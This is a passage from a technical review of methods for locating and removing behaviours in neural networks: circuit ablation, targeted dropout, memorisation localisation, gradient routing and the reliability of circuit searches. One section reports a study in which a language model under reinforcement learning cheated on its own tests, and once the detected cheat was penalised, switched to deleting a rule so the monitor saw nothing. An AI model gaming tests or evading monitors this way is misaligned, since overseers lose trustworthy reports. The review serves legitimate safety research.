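RESCUE is the best method on GSM8K for both models, but LoRA provides 8 of the 11 points gained in Qwen. Each figure comes from a single training run. RESCUE's 27-point lead in Llama is less informative than it looks, because LoRA made that model much worse. That drop suggests that the LoRA settings were unsuitable, not that fine-tuning without a circuit must fail.

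Part of Qwen's gain may also be unrelated to mathematical errors. Liu and colleagues also repaired mistakes on MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical questions. Training Qwen on these corrections raised its GSM8K accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, more than half the gain from training on mathematical ones. LoRA on the medical data raised it to 85 per cent. Llama showed no such effect. Perhaps the medical and mathematical corrections both taught Qwen to reason briefly and put its final answer in the expected format.

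### How much of the accuracy comes from the search examples

Liu and colleagues split each set of 100 variants into 80 for training and 20 for testing, but they report a single score for all 100. A circuit that scores 93 must get at least 13 of the 20 test problems right, even if it gets all 80 training problems right. The scores of 91 to 95 therefore imply some success on new variants, but the 76 per cent for shrinking groups could come entirely from the training problems. The test problems are also close copies of the training problems, with the same sequence of operations.

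Three quarters of the mixed set was available for training, so even 75.5 per cent accuracy is compatible with almost complete failure on the remaining quarter. The GSM8K test questions provide much better evidence that the mathematical repair generalises, because neither the search nor the training used them.

The medical repairs also carried over little to other questions. RESCUE raised accuracy on the medical repair set from 3 to 78.5 per cent in Qwen and from 0 to 81 per cent in Llama, compared with about 65 per cent for LoRA. On the public MedMCQA questions, Qwen went from 59 to 60 per cent and Llama stayed at 59. If the repair had corrected Qwen's other medical errors as often as those in the repair set, its MedMCQA score would have been about 91 per cent. Medical mistakes may have little in common with one another, and many probably come from missing knowledge that a model can't acquire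 from corrections to other questions.

### Does the mask locate the cause?

The main control used random circuits with the same number of rows in each matrix. For two patterns per model, Liu and colleagues started from ten random masks, ran the same optimisation and ablated the result. Closing an arbitrary set of rows wasn't enough. Average accuracy was between 0 and 13.5 per cent, and no random circuit exceeded 30 per cent, while the circuits from RESCUE reached 90 to 95 per cent.

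This control doesn't test the finished repair, because the researchers never trained the random rows. Chen and colleagues found no clear advantage in restricting fine-tuning to a located circuit over restricting it to random parts. Unless someone runs that comparison for RESCUE, its gains after training are weak evidence that it found the right rows.

Rewording the problems is a harder test of the location, because if the closed rows caused a mistake in reasoning, closing them should also help when the same problem is worded differently. In Llama, the average gain was 74.6 points on the original problems and 46.2 on the reworded ones, and two of the circuits worked almost as well as before. In Qwen, the average gain fell from 87.2 points to 15.0. Rewording alone raised Qwen's accuracy on misleading premises from 2 to 28 per cent, more than ablating the circuit then added. Much of what the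 Qwen circuits correct therefore seems to depend on the wording.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a different wording might lead to the same wrong answer by another route. They reran the whole search on two reworded sets per model, and the new circuits reached 94 to 96 per cent. In Qwen, each new circuit was about twice the size of the old one, which had reached only 42 and 25 per cent on those sets. They don't report how many rows the old and new circuits share. A large overlap would suggest a common cause with additions for each wording, while a small one would suggest that the search can find rows to correct almost any narrow set of problems. The second possibility is serious because the search has about a million switches and 80 training problems.

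An ablation can also correct an answer by steering the model, which means shifting its activations by a fixed amount in a useful direction. Write a row's output on problem $x$ as

$$n(x) = \mu + d(x)$$

where $\mu$ is its average over the set and $d(x)$ is the part that varies from problem to problem. If the row outputs 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 on three problems, setting it to zero mostly subtracts the same 5 each time. All the problems in a set have the same method of solution, so a fixed shift towards that method could correct nearly all of them without removing whatever caused the mistakes. The clean set gives limited protection against this, because a shift can be large enough to change these answers but too small to change more secure ones.

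Mean ablation, which keeps $\mu$ and removes only $d(x)$, would help to separate the two explanations. If the mistakes returned when researchers set the closed rows to their averages, the original ablation must have relied on the shift. Liu and colleagues report results only for setting rows to zero. A constant push towards the wrong method could itself count as a fault, but removing it should also help with reworded problems, and in Qwen it mostly didn't.

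RESCUE tests only whether mistakes disappear, not whether the circuit can produce them. One could test this by copying the rows' activations from a failed solution into a successful one and checking for the same wrong answer, in the spirit of exact error agreement.

### Strengthening the parts that help

The opposite approach also improves mathematical reasoning. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model already has parts that favour the right solution, but that other parts sometimes outweigh them. The weak support that Nikankin and colleagues measured fits this assumption better than it fits the idea of a faulty part.

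The method first finds the word at which a solution goes wrong. The model continues from longer and longer beginnings of the wrong solution. The turning point is the first word whose addition changes the final answer from right to wrong. In one problem about absent pupils, the model had written "6 girls were absent, but". It reached the right answer if the next word was "the" and a wrong one if it was "no".

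Prakash and colleagues then learn a mask over MLP neurons and the inputs to attention heads. A mask value $m$ multiplies a part's output $h$ by $1 + m$, so selecting a part doubles its output instead of removing it. They train the mask to select a small set of parts whose doubling favours the right word over the wrong one, then train only those parts for up to 50 steps. Accuracy on a set of school-level word problems improved by up to 11.4 per cent, and the smallest of these updates changed 1.59 per cent of the parts. Performance on tests of general knowledge barely changed.

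RESCUE selects parts because closing them helps, while this method selects parts because doubling them helps. Both then train the selected parts towards right answers, so success after training can't show which account of the original mistake is correct.

*Superweight Surgery*, a small experiment on the language model OLMo-1B, shows that a repair can work without reversing the original damage. Its author deleted a single weight, which made the model collapse, then trained a small patch to one row of weights. The patch recovered about 93 per cent of the lost performance through changes spread across the row, without restoring the missing weight.

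## Memorised examples and dropout aimed at chosen neurons

The repairs to arithmetic mistakes started with a trained model, but researchers can also use dropout during training to influence which parts of a network carry a behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout gave GPT-2 small its backup heads.

At each training step, dropout picks some neurons at random and sets their outputs to zero. Gomez, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout*, write this for one layer as

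$$Y = (X \odot M)\,W$$

where $X$ holds the values entering the layer, $W$ its weights and $M$ a random list of zeros and ones that multiplies $X$ entry by entry. At a drop rate of 0.5, the values 2, 4, 1 and 3 might become 2, 0, 0 and 3. The next step draws a new $M$. Since any neuron may be missing at any step, the others can't come to depend on it, and the network usually does better on new data. Ablation after training reveals what depends on a part, whereas dropout during training changes what comes to depend on it.

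### Choosing which neurons to drop

Gomez and colleagues prepare a network for pruning by applying dropout to the weights that matter least. At each step, they select the smallest fraction γ of the weights and drop each with probability α. With γ at 75 per cent and α at 50 per cent, each step drops 37.5 per cent of the weights on average. A small weight that turns out to be useful can still grow during steps when it isn't dropped.

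They tried these settings on a network with ten hidden neurons that classified CIFAR-10 pictures. Removing the smallest 75 per cent of the weights after ordinary training lowered accuracy from 38.1 to 26.1 per cent. After training with targeted dropout, accuracy was 40.1 per cent both before and after the removal.

Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2018), in *Excitation Dropout*, do the opposite and drop the neurons that contribute most to the right answer. For each training image, they divide the credit for that answer among a layer's $N$ neurons. They keep a neuron whose share is $e$ with probability

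$$p = 1 - \frac{(1-P)(N-1)\,e}{\big((1-P)N-1\big)\,e + P}$$

where $P$ is the probability of keeping a neuron with an average share. With ten neurons and $P$ at 0.5, a neuron with a tenth of the credit stays half the time, one with four tenths stays 14 per cent of the time, and one with none always stays.

Losing its most useful neurons forces the network to learn other ways to reach the answer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.9 per cent, compared with 80.0 for the best of three rival kinds of dropout. On Caltech256, a harder set with 256 classes, it was 35.8 compared with 28.9. Giving every image its own random mask did no better than ordinary dropout, so the gain came from the choice of neurons. Keshari, Singh and Vatsa (2019) got smaller gains from a similar idea in *Guided Dropout*. Dropping neurons at random from among the strong ones beat ordinary dropout on CIFAR-10 by 0.5 to 1.5 points,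 while always dropping the strongest changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

These results suggest that if the training data reward a mistake, applying dropout to the neurons behind it may teach the network to make the mistake another way. A safer plan is to assign neurons to the failure in advance, have the network learn it there during training, and then drop those neurons permanently. An early test of this plan used memorised training examples.

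### Where a classifier keeps wrong labels

A large network can memorise a training example even if its label is wrong. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave random wrong labels to 10 per cent of the pictures in a training set, then trained image classifiers until the classifiers reproduced nearly all the labels, right and wrong. Nothing in a picture of a cat supports the label "truck", so a network that learns to output "truck" for that picture must have memorised it.

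Maini and colleagues found that memorisation was not confined to particular layers, although earlier researchers had placed it in the last few. In every layer, the mislabelled tenth of the data contributed about as much to the gradient as all the rest. They also reset one layer at a time to its starting weights, froze the others and retrained that layer on correctly labelled pictures only. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly all the wrong labels, although the retraining data contained none of them. The other layers must have kept enough information to restore them.

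They then searched for the neurons behind single pictures, where a "neuron" in a convolutional layer means a whole channel.

1. Use gradients to estimate which neuron does most to support the network's answer on the chosen picture while mattering little on a random batch of others.
2. Set that neuron's output to zero.
3. Repeat until the answer changes.

To stop the search from exploiting the network's sensitivity to tiny changes in a picture, they averaged its predictions over five copies with random noise added. They tested 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. Changing the network's prediction required removing an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. More than 90 per cent of the memorised pictures needed fewer than ten. The neurons were scattered over many layers, and removing those for a mislabelled picture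 harmed predictions on the rest of the training set less than removing those for a correctly labelled one.

The count also detects wrong labels, with an AUC of 0.89. Another method, which measures how quickly a network forgets an example when training continues without it, reached 0.93.

A small count doesn't prove that five neurons store the label. If the network gives memorised answers by narrower margins, almost any damage will change them sooner. Matching the two groups by margin, as Zhang and colleagues did for GPT-2's errors, would help tell these explanations apart.

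### Giving each example its own neurons

In their other experiment, Maini and colleagues choose the neurons before training, so they don't have to find the right ones afterwards. They call the method example-tied dropout. In each layer, a fixed share of the neurons is always on. Each training example also gets a small set of the remaining neurons, which are on whenever that example comes up, and these sets can overlap. After training, they switch off all the neurons outside the always-on group.

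The table gives accuracy before and after this last step. For mislabelled pictures, "accuracy" is how often the model gives the wrong label from the training set, so lower is better.

| Pictures | Correctly labelled | Mislabelled | New test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 → 90.8% | 99.3 → 3.1% | 79.3 → 82.7% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 → 99.2% | 100 → 0.1% | 99.0 → 99.3% |
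| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.9 → 95.8% | 99.6 → 1.4% | 89.5 → 89.6% |

A network that had never seen the wrong labels would still sometimes predict them by chance. On CIFAR-10, the network is still wrong on 17.3 per cent of new pictures. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would predict any particular wrong class 1.9 per cent of the time, not far below the 3.1 per cent in the table. The same calculation gives 0.08 per cent for the digits and 1.2 per cent for the house numbers. Almost no trace of the memorised labels seems to remain in the shared neurons' answers.

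Two controls on CIFAR-10 suggest that the assigned neurons matter. A network with ordinary dropout learned 99.5 per cent of the wrong labels, and a network with most of its connections missing learned 99.8 per cent, so dropping neurons at random or limiting capacity didn't prevent memorisation. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent, but both figures come from running the same trained network in two ways, so the rise doesn't show that the method beats ordinary training.

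The drawback of example-tied dropout is that the network forgets unusual pictures. It forgot about 9 per cent of the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, or roughly 4,100 of 45,000. Most of the forgotten pictures that Maini and colleagues looked at were ambiguous, unlike the rest of their class, or mislabelled in the original collection. The method can't distinguish a strange but correctly labelled picture of a frog from a cat labelled "truck", because no other example helps the network to learn either one.

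Enlarging the shared group recovers accuracy on some of the rare pictures, but the network also gives more wrong labels. With the smallest sets per example, increasing the shared group from 10 to 60 per cent of the neurons raised accuracy on correctly labelled pictures from 84.2 to 93.0 per cent, and the share of wrong labels given from 2.9 to 4.9 per cent. Average test accuracy can't show whether this trade-off is worthwhile, because an application may depend on the rare cases that the network gets wrong.

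### Repeated text in language models

Language models memorise passages that occur many times in their training data, which is a problem when the passages are private or under copyright. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first tried to remove such passages after training. They trained small models on simple children's stories, 100 of which appeared 128 times each. In a second version, the repeated passages ended in strings of random tokens.

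Using integrated gradients to find the responsible neurons and then dropping them worked well for the random strings but much less well for the ordinary stories. Pruning also did more damage to the model's general ability when the target was a story. The model seems to memorise a natural story partly with the mechanisms it uses for all stories, whereas it can store a random string separately.

Next they forced a separation during training by letting repeated stories update only one group of neurons, the memorisation neurons, and letting all other stories update only the rest. The model learned more slowly because most of its neurons received no updates from the repeated stories, even though those stories also help the model learn general English. Deleting the memorisation neurons also hurt the model on new stories, and the damage grew as training went on.

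Ghosal and colleagues trace that damage to co-adaptation. The memorisation neurons were still active on every story, so the other neurons adjusted to them. Suppose the right output is 3 and a memorisation neuron adds 1. The other neurons then learn to supply 2, and deleting the memorisation neuron leaves an output of 2, even though no ordinary story changed that neuron's weights.

One method extends example-tied dropout to language models. Each document has an identifier that determines which neurons in a reserved pool are on, so repeats of a document always activate the same ones. In the main small-scale test, 70 per cent of the MLP neurons were shared by all documents, and each document activated 30 per cent of the pool. The shared neurons can't depend on any given reserved neuron, because it is off for most documents.

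The shared neurons also learn from repeated documents, so something must stop them from memorising those documents. The proposed explanation is interference. General patterns recur in many documents and grow stronger, while the details of one document fade as the model trains on others. The reserved neurons are trained on fewer other documents, so they retain the details.

With the pool deleted, the small model's loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about two thirds of the loss of a model that hadn't memorised them. Its loss on new stories stayed close to that of ordinary training. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, deletion closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorised and new stories. This reduces memorisation but leaves a good deal of it, and the study didn't test whether an attack could extract the passages. The method also depends on recognising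 repeats. It still worked when 10 per cent of them had wrong identifiers, but much less well at 50 per cent.

### Deciding where a capability will sit

Dropout switches neurons off in both directions: they neither contribute to the output nor learn from it. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, changes only the learning. If $a$ is a layer's output and $m$ a mask chosen for the current training example, the network computes

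$$m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \text{stop}(a)$$

where "stop" leaves a value unchanged but blocks its gradient. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the output is the same as without the mask. Only the neurons with $m = 1$ pass a learning signal back.

Cloud and colleagues make a capability removable by adding neurons to a model, routing the unwanted data to them during training and then deleting them. When labels are incomplete, routing has an advantage over leaving the unwanted data out. Cloud and colleagues attribute this advantage to absorption. For example, neurons that have learned from labelled virology texts also become active on unlabelled ones. These neurons help to predict the unlabelled texts, so the rest of the network makes smaller errors on those texts and has less to learn from them.

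Researchers trained a small model on children's stories and treated stories about forests as the unwanted data. Routing removed more than filtering did whenever some of the forest stories lacked labels. It also made the model worse on other stories, and this effect grew as the researchers routed more data.

They then routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", in a model with 700 million weights. Deleting the chosen neurons hurt the model's performance slightly more on general web text than on texts about dangerous biology, so deletion alone was not selective for biology. After brief training on web text and then on two of the biology texts, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The gap was almost as large when the researchers excluded the 20 routed tokens, which suggests that the neurons had learned more than those words.

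In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed the method in a way that should reduce co-adaptation. They reserved one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer and treated three kinds of text differently.

| Text | Reserved parts during the run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | on | reserved parts only |
| Labelled as wanted | off | all other parts |
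| Unlabelled | on | all parts |

Training on wanted text with the reserved parts switched off prepares the model to work after those parts are deleted. Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that they trained on Wikipedia. The resulting model was worse at biology than two models trained on filtered data, one without the biology articles and one also without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It was better at those neighbouring subjects than the second filtered model. The method needed 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance.

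Relearning biology took 350 steps of further training, the same as for the strictly filtered model, while a model treated with a standard unlearning method relearned it in 50. In a separate test with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much as an ordinary model would from about 1 million.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules and to models of up to 5 billion weights. One model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting different modules from it approximated five separately trained models with different data filtered out. When every text had a correct label, training a filtered model and adding the knowledge back with LoRA worked about as well as the modules. With half the labels missing,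 the modules isolated the knowledge better than either LoRA or filtering. Anthropic, which collaborated on the study, has not applied the method to its production models.

These methods avoid the hardest problem in editing facts, which is finding the weights that store them. But they don't work on models already trained in the ordinary way, and developers have to specify the unwanted capability before training starts.

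### Routing a failure that a monitor only partly sees

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Of the 2026 studies, theirs comes closest to dropping neurons assigned to a known failure. They trained Qwen3-8B to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The model also had to return the code that tests its answer, so it could cheat by returning a test that always passes, deleting the rule that each number may be used once, or substituting an easier problem. A monitor could recognise only the first of these cheats.

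Lowering the reward for flagged attempts taught the model to avoid that cheat and instead delete the rule, which it did on about 26 per cent of its attempts. The monitor would have reported no cheating.

Ward and colleagues use the monitor to decide which weights to update, and leave the reward unchanged. They freeze the original model and add two groups of neurons to every MLP layer. They update only the "forget" group on attempts the monitor flags, and both groups on all others. They also train the model on a separate coding task with the forget group turned off. After training, they delete the forget group.

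Before the deletion, the model cheated on up to 38 per cent of attempts. Afterwards it almost never cheated, and on a version of the task that allows no cheating it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the model they started from. As a control, they trained both groups of neurons on every attempt and still deleted one group. That model solved as many problems as the routed one but cheated on about 22 per cent of attempts, so deleting extra neurons isn't enough without the routing.

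This experiment provides little evidence about whether deletion removes cheats that the monitor misses, because such cheats never became common in training. The model was already getting full reward from the cheat it knew. Six toy tasks with a much smaller model are more informative. In one, adding "actually" or "indeed" to an answer earned extra reward, and the monitor recognised only "actually". In some of these tasks, the model used the undetected forms throughout training, and deletion still suppressed them.

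Models trained with this method often learned the intended task less well than a model trained with a reward penalty. Ward and colleagues suggest that some useful skills end up in the forget group and are lost when it is removed. The method can also fail if what the forget group learns from detected cheats has too little in common with undetected cheats.

### How to test dropout on a located circuit

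The researchers in these studies all either aimed dropout at neurons chosen for their general importance or assigned the failure to a part of the network before the network had learned it. None of them located a failure circuit in a trained model and then trained the model further with dropout on that circuit. SHIFT with retraining comes close, since it retrains the last layer of the biography classifier with the gender features kept off, which amounts to a drop rate of 100 per cent.

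A direct test could start from any of the error circuits described earlier and continue training in four ways:

- with dropout on the located circuit, at a rate of 50 per cent, say
- with the same dropout on random sets of neurons, matched to the circuit in number per layer and in typical activity
- with ordinary dropout over the whole network
- with no dropout

The ordinary dropout should remove as many neurons per step as the targeted dropout, a precaution Gomez and colleagues also took. If the circuit holds 1 per cent of the neurons and each is off half the time, the ordinary dropout rate across the whole network should be 0.5 per cent. Every version needs the same data, the same number of steps and several runs.

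The researchers would then measure mistakes and correct answers on new examples, with the circuit on and with it ablated. Suppose a model makes the mistake on 40 per cent of the relevant examples, and on 5 per cent with the circuit ablated. If further training with targeted dropout changed those figures to 20 and 20, the model would make the mistake less often, but other parts of the network would have learned to make it. Figures of 5 and 5 would mean that the model had stopped relying on the circuit without building a substitute. A new search for the circuit after training could confirm either result.

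The choice of training data could determine the result. When trained on the biographies of only male professors and female nurses, a classifier that loses some of its gender features can switch to evidence about the profession or to gender features that the search missed, since both fit the data equally well. The experiment should therefore include a second version with some female professors and male nurses. If targeted dropout helped only in that version, and dropping random neurons helped as much, the improvement would be due to the new examples and not to the located circuit.

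## Circuits that pass the tests without being the model's own

Applying dropout to a located circuit makes sense only if the trained network uses that circuit. This is hard to check in an ordinary network, where even a simple behaviour can involve more connections than anyone can read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2025) describes an attempt to make circuits readable by training small language models in which almost every weight is zero.

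### A model with very few connections

Gao and colleagues train models on Python code. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. Over the first half of training, they reduce the share they keep, down to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. The nodes in their circuits are much smaller than attention heads or MLP layers. Each node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads or writes a single number in the residual stream. Each edge is a single nonzero weight.

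The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they learned a mask over the nodes, much as Edge Pruning does over edges, and mean-ablated the nodes it switched off. They trained the mask to do well on the task using few nodes, whereas Edge Pruning trains its mask to match the full model's predictions. They kept just enough nodes to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.86 for the right continuation. They also rescaled and shifted the final logits, because pruning left the model's probabilities poorly calibrated.

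One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at any opening mark, and another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. For example, if that value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the head gives the opening mark 0.9 of its attention, the head outputs +0.9 or −0.9. The sign determines which mark the model writes. Only 41 edges connect the two neurons and the head's channels to the rest of the network, so a reader could plausibly have found this circuit without knowing the task.

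Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code equally well. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. When they ablated the circuits and kept the rest of the network, performance on the tasks collapsed, so the circuits also passed the test of necessity.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect to build frontier models this way. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

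### Thirty nodes for a nonsense task

In February 2026, a researcher who repeated the work on models trained on simple stories reported that the pruning can produce circuits the model doesn't use. The main result mostly held, since sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and some sparse models did on the third. About 10 nodes were enough for one of the tasks, which was to follow a phrase about a named person with "he" or "she".

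The researcher then changed the answers, so that the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time. This circuit was three times the size of the real one, which is somewhat reassuring, but pruning can evidently assemble a new circuit for a task as well as find one the model already uses.

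Comparing the same nodes before and after pruning showed that they can behave differently in the pruned circuit. In the intact model, one head attends strongly from the last word to the person's name. Pruning removed every node that controls where this head attends, so the head spread its attention evenly over the sentence. It still worked because the only values left for it to copy came from nodes that respond to names. In another circuit, a node identified questions after pruning but not in the intact model. These nodes resemble the inactive neurons that pruning revived in image classifiers.

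A third task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Every sentence used for pruning paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender, and the intact model got 81 per cent of such sentences right. The researcher pruned the model 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those runs returned a circuit that was almost always wrong when the genders matched, so someone who pruned the model only once could have ended up with either kind of circuit.

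In these experiments, the researcher replaced ablated nodes with zero, which had given smaller circuits than the averages used at OpenAI. The researcher suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that the one for choosing a pronoun would have needed about 100 nodes. The results are therefore evidence against the search method, not against training with sparse weights, and they don't show that the quotation-mark circuit is wrong.

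### Rescaling and cancellation

Layer normalisation can let a pruned circuit pass a test without working as the full model does. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the stream by its overall size. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.3 in the direction that raises the right logit, and the whole stream has size 30. After division, their combined contribution is 3 / 30, or 0.1. A circuit that keeps only one of those nodes contributes 0.3 before division, but if pruning has shrunk the stream to size 1.5, the contribution after division is 0.2. The circuit now favours the right answer twice as strongly as the full model, using only one of the ten nodes.

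Zhang had capped this rescaling when extracting circuits from vision transformers. In a replication of the sparse-model work, freezing it at the intact model's values meant that circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. When both names had the same gender, freezing also produced circuits that performed better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so rescaling can't be the whole problem.

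A search that ablates everything outside the circuit at once can also exploit cancellation. Say two nodes outside the circuit add +5 and −5 to the right logit. Removing both changes nothing, although each has a large effect, and a search over thousands of switches can find many such combinations. Researchers who work on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler components, met the same difficulty. They first switched to ablating random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant parts, and later to subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible. Removing only the +5 node lowers the logit by 5 and exposes the mistake. The adversarial version asks for a circuit that keeps

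$$\max_{S \subseteq U} D\big(M \,\|\, M_{-S}\big)$$

small, where $U$ contains all the parts outside the circuit, $M_{-S}$ is the model with the subset $S$ ablated, and $D$ measures how far its output moves from that of the intact model $M$. The adversary has to choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs. If it could choose a new one for every input, it could break even a good circuit by exploiting noise.

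A circuit that leaves out a redundant route can still pass this test, so researchers would also need to ablate the circuit itself.

### Eighty-five circuits in a tiny network

Better ablations can rule out some false circuits, but more than one candidate may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit as a separate network, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

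Knowing which neurons are in the circuit didn't settle what they compute either. A network could calculate XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". On average, the neurons of a working circuit were consistent with 536 different assignments of logic gates. Méloux and colleagues also started from a proposed algorithm and looked for neurons whose values match its intermediate steps, including when a researcher changes those values. They found perfect matches for two different XOR algorithms in the same network.

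The median number of explanations grew from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. The number fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several functions at once, perhaps because it had fewer spare neurons. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These counts overstate the problem in one respect, because circuits only had to give the right answers. A working circuit with a useless neuron added therefore counts as a second one. Requiring circuits to be as small as possible would remove many of these, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask whether the explanation needs to be unique. Any circuit that lets someone predict or control the network may be enough if that is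 all they want, but not if they want to know which part produced a particular mistake.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

When researchers have several candidate circuits, they usually keep the one with the best faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this picks the right one by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on one set of prompts. On a second set, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, including when the model was wrong. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness agrees with the model less often.

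The circuits came from 30 runs each of EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a method that learns a mask over edges. The four tasks were name completion, year spans, Python documentation and acronyms. On the year-span task, the researchers counted any later year as correct instead of requiring the model's own answer. The table gives the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked and, in brackets, the average loss of agreement in percentage points.

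| Search method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Learned edge mask | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Random choice would misrank about half of the pairs, so faithfulness is informative under resampling and close to useless in some of the other columns. The losses under resampling are small. Each of the 100 test prompts counts for one point, so many of the misranked pairs are nearly tied. For circuits from a learned mask, choosing by faithfulness under zero ablation leads to much larger losses. Under resampling, using logit or probability differences instead of KL divergence gave similar misranking rates.

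Geng and colleagues measured agreement using resample ablation too, so "worse" means only that the circuit reproduces the model's answers less closely when everything around it has been replaced. The result doesn't show whether the intact model uses the circuit.

They blame the replaced surroundings for the misranking. The parts inside a circuit still compute as usual, but many of their inputs now come from another prompt or an average, which affects some circuits more than others. To test this, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside each circuit, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections, typically those entering a single node, was enough. With so many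 attempts, some reversals will occur by chance, and the pairs were chosen because their misranking was persistent. The result is still good evidence that a few missing inputs can determine which circuit looks best.

### Why searches return different circuits

A search can return a different circuit when the prompts change, and researchers had offered three explanations by 2026. These researchers mostly compare circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 have an index of 60 / 140, or 0.43.

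Statistical noise is the explanation that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, emphasise. A search method wants an edge's average effect over every prompt of a certain kind,

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\big[S(e, x, x')\big]$$

where $S$ is the effect of patching edge $e$ in prompt $x$ with its value from the corrupted prompt $x'$. It can only average over a sample. In GPT-2 small, the researchers measured these effects exactly on the name-completion task and found that they varied greatly between prompts of the same kind. Estimates such as EAP add error of their own. Selecting the top edges then magnifies small differences. If the cut-off is 0.100, an edge that scores 0.101 on one sample and 0.099 on the next enters one circuit and not the other. Méloux and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the prompts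 with replacement, repeating the whole search on each, and reporting how much the circuits overlap. The resampling behind Certified Circuits serves a similar purpose.

Better scoring removes some of this noise. Wu and colleagues noticed that EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by its average slope, even if the activation hardly moves for most of the route between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Their method, CEAP, weights each slope by how far the activation moved at that step:

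$$I = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^{k}\big)$$

Here $M$ is the measure of behaviour, $a$ the activation and $x^k$ the input after $k$ of $K$ steps. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for three steps and rises to 1 in the fourth, while the slopes of $M$ with respect to $a$ are 4, 4, 4 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the activation by the average slope, which gives a score of 1 × 3 = 3. CEAP gives a score of 0, because the slope was 0 in the step where the activation changed. On four language models, circuits that CEAP found from different samples overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

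Rewording a prompt can change which circuit is found. When Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt in a verb-agreement task, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost no edges with circuits from the other. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that a circuit for the whole task may not exist. The problem remains in OpenAI's sparse models, where circuits for different templates overlapped more as weights became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks.

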